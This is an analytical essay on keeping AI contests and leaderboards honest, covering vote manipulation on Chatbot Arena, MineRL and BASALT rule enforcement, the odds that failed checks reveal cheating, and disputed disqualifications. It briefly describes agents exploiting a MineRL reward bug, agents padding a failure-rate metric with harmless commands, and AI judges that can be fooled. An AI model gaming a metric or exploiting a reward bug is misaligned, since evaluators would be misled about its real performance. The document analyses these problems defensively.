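| Compare each voter's choices with those of typical users | Caught attackers who voted at random in other matches | The attacker can follow the public ranking in those matches |
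| Publish slightly altered ratings | Caught attackers who copied the published ranking | The public ranking becomes less accurate |
| Discard votes for a model with less than a 30% predicted chance of winning | Target still rose six or seven places, instead of nine or ten | Also discards honest votes for the underdog |

The last defence, the filter, could seriously distort results in BASALT. If one agent beats another 75% of the time, the filter discards every win by the weaker agent, so the stronger one appears to win every time.

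Making each vote more expensive may work better than detecting bad votes. Without any defences, the attack costs about $440, nearly all of it for training the classifier. Logins and vote limits force an attacker to obtain many accounts. The site could also ignore votes on previously used questions. The attacker would then have to train a new classifier for each question, at about $2.20 each, or roughly $450,000 for 206,000 questions. But this wouldn't stop a developer who had built a hidden mark into its own model's answers.

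BASALT's raters saw videos of Minecraft agents without team names, but a team could still identify its agent to a bribed rater by making it turn around twice at the start. Reviewers should check the code for pointless movements like this.

It is harder to become a voter in a BASALT contest than on a public website, but far fewer corrupt votes could change the result. The 3,049 answers in 2022 gave each agent only about 90 comparisons per task. Organisers should therefore assign the pairs themselves and limit how many each rater judges. They can also recalculate the ranking without each rater's answers in turn. If the winner changes, they need more comparisons from other people before awarding the prize. This check wouldn't detect a group of raters working together, or one person with several accounts, so organisers also need to verify who the raters are.

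### Testing many versions and publishing the best

A developer can gain an advantage even when every vote is honest. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private versions of its models on Chatbot Arena shortly before releasing Llama 4. The site didn't require developers to publish every version's score, so a developer could release the version with the highest score, which would reflect luck as well as quality.

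To measure how much luck affected the scores, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, and nine models ranked between them. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which made both models and competes on the leaderboard.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* argues that the gap between the two identical copies was statistical noise because their margins of error overlapped. It also rejects a simulation in which private testing added as much as 100 points, saying the researchers chose the spread between versions arbitrarily. LMArena estimates that testing 50 versions adds about 11 points after 3,000 votes and that the advantage disappears as new votes arrive. It adds that any developer could test several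 versions and that the policy had been public since March 2024.

The objection about noise doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer who picks the highest of several scores is exploiting noise. The identical copies had margins of error of about 21 points either way. If these are 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 21 points too high on average. LMArena is right that later votes remove this kind of luck, but a developer still benefits from learning which style voters prefer, and can learn this much better from 27 tests than from one.

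Llama 4 is also a documented case of tuning a model to please voters. Willison (2025) quotes the site's statement that Meta should have made it clearer that its experimental entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The site then added the publicly released version separately. A reader who saw only the first score could have mistaken it for the released model's score.

Singh and colleagues recommended publishing every score, including those of private versions, and limiting each developer to about three versions at a time. The operators chose a milder remedy. If a developer has tested more than ten versions in parallel, they mark its score as provisional until the released model has received 2,000 new votes. The site, since renamed Arena, limits its leaderboard to models that are generally available to the public, according to its policy *Live and Community-Driven LLM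 Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026. It also publishes its ranking code and part of its data, and has logged changes to its methods since July 2025. Outsiders can therefore check the calculation, but they can't count the private tests from a partial release of votes.

BASALT removed most of the effect of luck on the final score by collecting new judgements after the deadline. A team could submit ten versions to the public leaderboard and keep the one that happened to do best, but the leaderboard votes didn't count towards its final score. Selecting a version this way is legitimate as long as the final judging uses only new judgements. The team may still have learned what raters like, which the organisers wanted.

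### Replacing people with AI judges or logs

Using an AI judge avoids the risk of a bored or bribed human judge. In *BEDD*, Milani and colleagues propose automated judging to give teams quick feedback while they develop an agent, but they require people for the final evaluation. Their collection of human comparisons could help researchers train an AI judge.

Experience with language models supports this caution. Arena-Hard is a fixed set of 500 questions on which an AI model judges the answers. Singh and colleagues report that its results have a 98.6% correlation with Chatbot Arena's, so it seems a good substitute for human voters. But when they trained versions of a model on different mixtures of data, raising the share of Chatbot Arena data from zero to 70% increased the win rate on Arena-Hard from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tests. LMArena replied that this shows nothing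 about the real leaderboard, because Arena-Hard uses no human votes.

If LMArena is right, an AI judge can rank ordinary models much as people do and still overrate a model trained for the test. Min and colleagues also cite research showing that AI judges can favour longer answers or the answer in a particular position, and that attackers can fool them. A team may also be able to consult an AI judge thousands of times in private, which it could not do with a panel of strangers. Organisers who use an AI judge should keep its exact instructions secret and limit the number of queries.

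Arena has also begun to score agents partly on what they do instead of how people rate them. Under a change recorded in Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* in autumn 2026, one measure is the share of an agent's typed commands that fail. In November, Arena reorganised its agent leaderboard around six narrower indexes, according to Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes*. Biased raters can't affect a count of failed commands, but an agent could improve its failure rate by running harmless extra commands that always succeed.

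Milani and colleagues suggest using right mouse clicks as a rough measure of how many blocks a Minecraft agent places, since people building a house click about 180 times. They warn against training an agent to increase such a number, because it could click repeatedly without building anything. Organisers can still use logs to check the raters. If a rater reports that an agent built a house and the log shows that it never placed a block, someone should watch the video again.

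## Ruling on a suspected violation

When an entry fails a check, the organisers still have to decide whether the team cheated. Under AIcrowd's rules for BASALT 2022, a team whose retrained agent was significantly worse could stay in the contest if there was a legitimate reason. For other violations, the organisers would invite the team to appeal and remove the entry unless the appeal succeeded. They also reserved the right to disqualify anyone they found cheating "at any point" and compared this to a journal retracting a paper.

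The rules had no standard of proof, no deadline for a reply and no designated person to hear an appeal. Organisers can avoid many bad decisions by working in a fixed order: saving the evidence, looking for their own mistakes, questioning the team, hearing an appeal, deciding and publishing the reasons.

### Saving the evidence and looking for organiser error

Organisers should copy all the evidence before they contact the team. In Diamond 2020, according to Guss and colleagues, teams submitted entries by tagging a version of their code in an online repository. AIcrowd's system then packaged that code with the software it needed in a container image. Organisers should keep their own copies of the code and the image, because a team may still be able to edit its repository. They should also save the trained weights, logs, videos and raters' answers, as well as the game version and random seeds,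 without which neither side can repeat a disputed run.

The 2019 Diamond contest shows why organisers should suspect their own software early. Several entries had earned rewards that should have been impossible. AIcrowd's *Announcement* traced the scores to a bug that let agents collect the same reward repeatedly in old versions of MineRL. An agent that learns by trial and error can learn to exploit such a bug without anyone intending it. The organisers gave every team five more submissions, asked teams to retrain their agents and said they would rerun top entries that had used the old software. They later restarted the round as "Round 1.5" and kept the earlier scores only as a record.

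A software change can also lower an honest entry's score. X3, the winner of Diamond's research track in 2021, scored above 100 in its own tests but 76.97 on the organisers' platform. *JueWu-MC* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2021) attributes the drop to an update of MineRL from version 0.3.7 to 0.4.2, which it says hurt many teams. Diamond scored only the retrained agent, so X3 lost points but faced no accusation. Under BASALT's rules, X3's drop of at least 23% could have started an investigation. The organisers could have tested X3's explanation by running the same agent on both versions.

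### Questioning the team

If the organisers find no mistake of their own, they should send the team specific written questions, such as where a number came from or which program made a file. A general question like "did you cheat?" gives an honest team nothing to explain.

The entry from HelloWorld, the original runner-up in 2020, shows how much an answer can matter. *SEIHAI* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes a controller that switches between skills such as chopping trees and crafting a pickaxe. The team labelled the controller's training data using the minimum number of logs needed for the tools. A reviewer could easily mistake this for a hand-written switch, which the rules banned. But the controller was a trained network, and the paper reports that the team took the minimum from the demonstrations, which the organisers allowed.

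A paper's wording can mislead in the same way. Lin and colleagues write that they used "reward shaping" to give X3's agent more reward as it approached rewarding states. Diamond banned hand-written rewards of this kind, so whether X3 complied depends on how the program recognised those states. The organisers let the result stand.

Organisers should record permissions where every team can see them. In the 2020 Diamond contest and BASALT 2022, answers on the official FAQ page overrode informal ones given by email or, in BASALT, on Discord. This keeps the rules consistent, but a team may have built its entry around an informal answer. If the FAQ later contradicts that answer, the organisers should give the team time to change its entry and shouldn't treat its earlier work as cheating.

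Someone who did not make the original finding should hear the appeal. BASALT 2022 had outside advisors who chose the research prizes, and one of them could have heard appeals. The team should see the evidence and have a fixed time to reply, perhaps two weeks. The organisers may need to withhold details of a detection method they plan to use again, but the team has to know which rule it is accused of breaking and which part of its entry is in question.

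### How much a failed check proves

Suppose 5% of entries involve cheating, and a check flags 80% of those but also 10% of honest entries. In a contest with 2,000 entries, the check flags 80 of the 100 that involve cheating and 190 of the 1,900 honest ones. Only 80 of the 270 flagged entries, or about 30%, involve cheating.

The same calculation in odds makes it easier to add more evidence:

odds of cheating after the check = odds before × (chance that a cheat fails / chance that an honest entry fails)

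The odds that an entry cheated start at 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. A cheating entry is eight times as likely to fail the check as an honest one, so a failure raises the odds to 8 to 19. If the entry then fails a second check with the same error rates, and the two checks make their mistakes independently, the odds rise to 64 to 19, a probability of 77%.

| Result | Cheating entries | Honest entries | Share that cheated |
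|---|---|---|---|
| All entries | 100 | 1,900 | 5% |
| Fails one check | 80 | 190 | 30% |
| Fails two independent checks | 64 | 19 | 77% |
| Fails two checks with a shared weakness | 64 | 114 | 36% |

In the last row, an honest entry that fails one check has a 60% chance of failing the other for the same reason. For example, if the organisers retrain an entry twice on the wrong version of the game, an honest agent will probably do badly both times. The second failure adds little evidence against the team, raising the share only from 30% to 36%. Reading the code would be a better next check because using the wrong game version can't add a hidden script to the code. Two AI judges that read the same ambiguous log can also make the same mistake, even if they run on different models.

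Two checks can also miss the same cheats. For example, retraining an agent and comparing its videos with the original both tend to miss a script in the program that runs the agent. With the error rates above, an entry that passes two independent checks has about a 0.3% chance of being a cheat. If the second check misses every cheat that the first one missed, the chance is 1.3%, no better than after one check.

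Requiring two failures protects honest teams but lets more cheats through. In the example, only 64 of the 100 cheating entries fail both independent checks. Organisers can save work by running the less laborious check on every finalist and the other only on those that fail it.

Nobody knows how common cheating is in these contests, but it is probably more common among finalists than among all entrants, because cheating tends to raise a team's score. If 20% of finalists cheat, a finalist that fails a single check has a 67% probability of having cheated. But even if all three leading teams are honest, the check has a 27% chance of flagging at least one of them.

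### When the evidence is strong enough

How sure the organisers need to be depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If they think disqualifying an honest team is nine times as bad as letting a cheating team keep its place, they should disqualify only when the probability of cheating is above 90%. In the example, two failed checks are not enough, but a third independent failure would raise the probability to 96%.

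A single piece of direct evidence can raise the probability of cheating just as much. Suppose half of all cheating entries contain a file of trained weights disguised as images, but only one honest entry in 1,000 does. Finding such a file would raise the probability from the same 5% to 96%. The team also knows exactly what it has to explain, whereas if a retrained agent merely performs worse, the team may have no explanation except bad luck.

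BASALT's rule is hard on such a team, because it disqualifies anyone whose discrepancy the organisers can't find a legitimate reason for. Chance should count as a legitimate reason when honest training runs vary this much. If more reruns and a review of the code don't settle the case, the organisers could rank the team by its retrained agent, as Diamond did, without accusing it of cheating. In BASALT this would require new human comparisons, but only for the disputed entry.

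### The Deepfake Detection Challenge

In a 2020 dispute, Facebook (now Meta) and a contest team largely agreed on what the team had done but disagreed about what the rules meant. The contest, hosted on Kaggle, offered $1 million in prizes for programs that detect deepfakes, which are videos that use AI to fake a person's face or voice. Facebook removed the top two teams in the preliminary ranking for using outside data that the rules did not allow.

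Synced's *Facebook and Kaggle Face Backlash After Disqualifying Apparent ‘Deepfake Detection Challenge’ Winner* describes the dispute with the original leader, a team called All Faces Are Real. The team had trained its program partly on a public collection of faces from Flickr and partly on faces it had taken from YouTube videos with a CC-BY licence, which permits commercial use. The contest's rules allowed external data if it was free for every participant and the team posted it on the forum before the deadline. The team said it had met these conditions.

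Facebook relied on a separate rule about the documents winners had to supply. Facebook asked the team for permission from the individuals who appeared in the data, but the team could not identify them. According to the team, Facebook also said that some of the data "clearly appears to infringe third party rights" but did not specify which data. The team replied that it had not knowingly broken any rule, and asked why Kaggle had never explained that external data also had to meet the stricter requirements for winners.

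Facebook had a legitimate concern, because a CC-BY licence comes from whoever holds the copyright in a video, and the people in it may never have agreed to anything. But the team also had a strong objection about the rules. Synced reports that many participants had called the external-data rule ambiguous. Selim Seferbekov, who won after the removals, had asked how the organisers would check compliance. He also asked about using YouTube videos, and got no answer for three months.

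Kaggle could have avoided much of this by answering that question and asking every team for the documents it required from winners before the deadline, when a team could still remove doubtful data and retrain. Once the dispute began, Facebook could have let All Faces Are Real retrain without the disputed images and tested the new program on the same hidden videos. This would have shown how much the images had helped, though other teams might reasonably have objected to a second chance after the deadline.

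The announcement should also have separated eligibility from misconduct, since a team that described its training honestly can still be ineligible for a prize because it lacks a document. The rules limited any claim to the team's actual expenses, up to $10, so the team had little recourse outside the contest and an independent appeal within it was even more important.

### The original winner of MineRL 2020

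By contrast, almost nothing about the 2020 Diamond case is public. Kanervisto and colleagues mention the disqualification in a footnote, which gives the team's score as over 70 but doesn't name the team. In Guss and colleagues' original results table, only cit-ec.de scored above 70 in the final, with 72.51.

No public source explains which rule the team broke, how the organisers found the violation or what the team said in reply. No thread title in AIcrowd's forum for the contest mentions the disqualification. The violation could have been deliberate deception or a misunderstanding of what the rules allowed.

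The disqualification probably came between three and nine months after the winners were announced. According to AIcrowd's *Winner Announcement during AI and Gaming Research Summit*, the organisers planned to announce the winners on 23 February 2021. Guss and colleagues still listed cit-ec.de first in June, but by November Mao and colleagues were claiming first place for HelloWorld.

The winning entry had got through a final that used retraining, new textures and obfuscation. The timing of the code review may have been a weakness, because the procedure in AIcrowd's 2020 rules called for inspecting the leading teams' code at the end of Round 1 but listed no inspection for Round 2. In Round 1, cit-ec.de had scored just 6.40 in a track that allowed learning only from demonstrations. It then moved to the track that also allowed practice in the game, so even a perfect review of its Round 1 code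 would have revealed little about the winning entry. In 2021 the organisers checked code in both rounds, though they don't say this case was the reason.

The jump from 6.40 to 72.51 was a good reason to look closely at the new code but weak evidence of cheating. HelloWorld's score also rose between the rounds, from 19.84 to 39.55, which Mao and colleagues attribute to agents the team had added for two later stages of the task. Organisers could ask every finalist for a list of changes since the previous round, so that reviewers know where to start.

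Without a published reason, future organisers can't tell which check failed, and other researchers can't tell which parts of the team's method are still reliable. The omission is also unfair to the team, since readers may assume something worse than what happened. The organisers could have named the rule, described the evidence in a paragraph and included the team's reply. In the PetFinder case, the published explanation of how the team hid its answers gives other organisers something specific to look for.

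### Fitting the checks into the schedule

Organisers often have to rule on suspected violations shortly before a conference. BASALT's 2021 evaluation ended only about a week before the workshop, even with no suspected violation to resolve, so an appeal with a two-week deadline would have run past the event. AIcrowd (2021) congratulated the winners the day before the top three teams presented their methods.

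Organisers could divide the three months (13 weeks) that Shah and colleagues recommend into one week for saving the entries and running automatic checks, five for human judging, two for retraining and reading code, two for further tests and questions, two for appeals, and one for writing and publishing the decisions.

The alternative is to announce the final result after the conference. At the 2022 workshop, the BASALT organisers presented only preliminary results, according to NeurIPS's *Competition results and highlights* (2022). The 2020 Diamond winners had to wait more than two months after the conference. Organisers who do this should label the ranking provisional and hold the prize money until appeals are over.

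When time is short, organisers should start retraining immediately, because it can take four days but needs little attention from reviewers except when people have to give feedback. They should retrain the fourth-placed team's entry as well as the top three, since a disqualification could otherwise move an unchecked team into a prize position.

While the machines run, reviewers can list the files each program opens, search for network connections and read the code that chooses the agent's actions. These checks take hours and can produce direct evidence. Reviewers should send questions to teams as they arise, because replies can take longer than reading the code. They need to collect large sets of new human comparisons only if a specific doubt remains that could change who wins a prize.

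### Correcting the record after a late disqualification

More time would not have caught every violation. The PetFinder team kept its win for nine months, so BASALT's right to disqualify a team at any point is reasonable. But organisers who claim this right should keep the evidence for as long as they might disqualify a team. Otherwise a team accused years later may have no way to show what its program did.

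A journal that retracts a paper normally leaves it online with a notice. The MineRL organisers corrected the 2020 ranking in their next report, but the correction is easy to miss. In June 2026 the conference proceedings page for Guss and colleagues' report still had no notice about the disqualification. The page should have one, because the report's results table, average scores and count of seven teams with points in the final all include the removed entry. Someone who knows what the violation was should also review the report's conclusions about obfuscation and reproducibility.

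The team's own work needs a narrower correction. *Critic Guided Segmentation of Rewarding Objects in First-Person Views* (Melnik, Harter and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to find tree trunks in images using only the game's rewards, and calls it part of the winning 2020 solution. The word "winning" is out of date. The main experiment compares the areas the program marks with the true tree trunks, and the method scored 0.41 against 0.22 for a standard alternative, where 1 is a perfect match. These scores don't depend on the contest ranking, and nothing published about the disqualification shows that they are wrong.

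Other teams' papers can mislead readers even when they use the corrected ranking. Mao and colleagues and Lin and colleagues both leave the removed team out of their 2020 results without explaining why. Lin and colleagues point out that X3's score of 76.97 is higher than the combined score of all the 2020 competitors (75.25). The total would be 147.76 with the removed entry, so a reader who checks the claim against Guss and colleagues' table will think Lin and colleagues made a mistake.

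Organisers should keep a disqualified score on the leaderboard, clearly marked, with the date of the decision, the reason for it and the corrected ranks. They should also send a notice of the decision to the proceedings' publisher and to every team whose rank changed, so that later papers can cite it.
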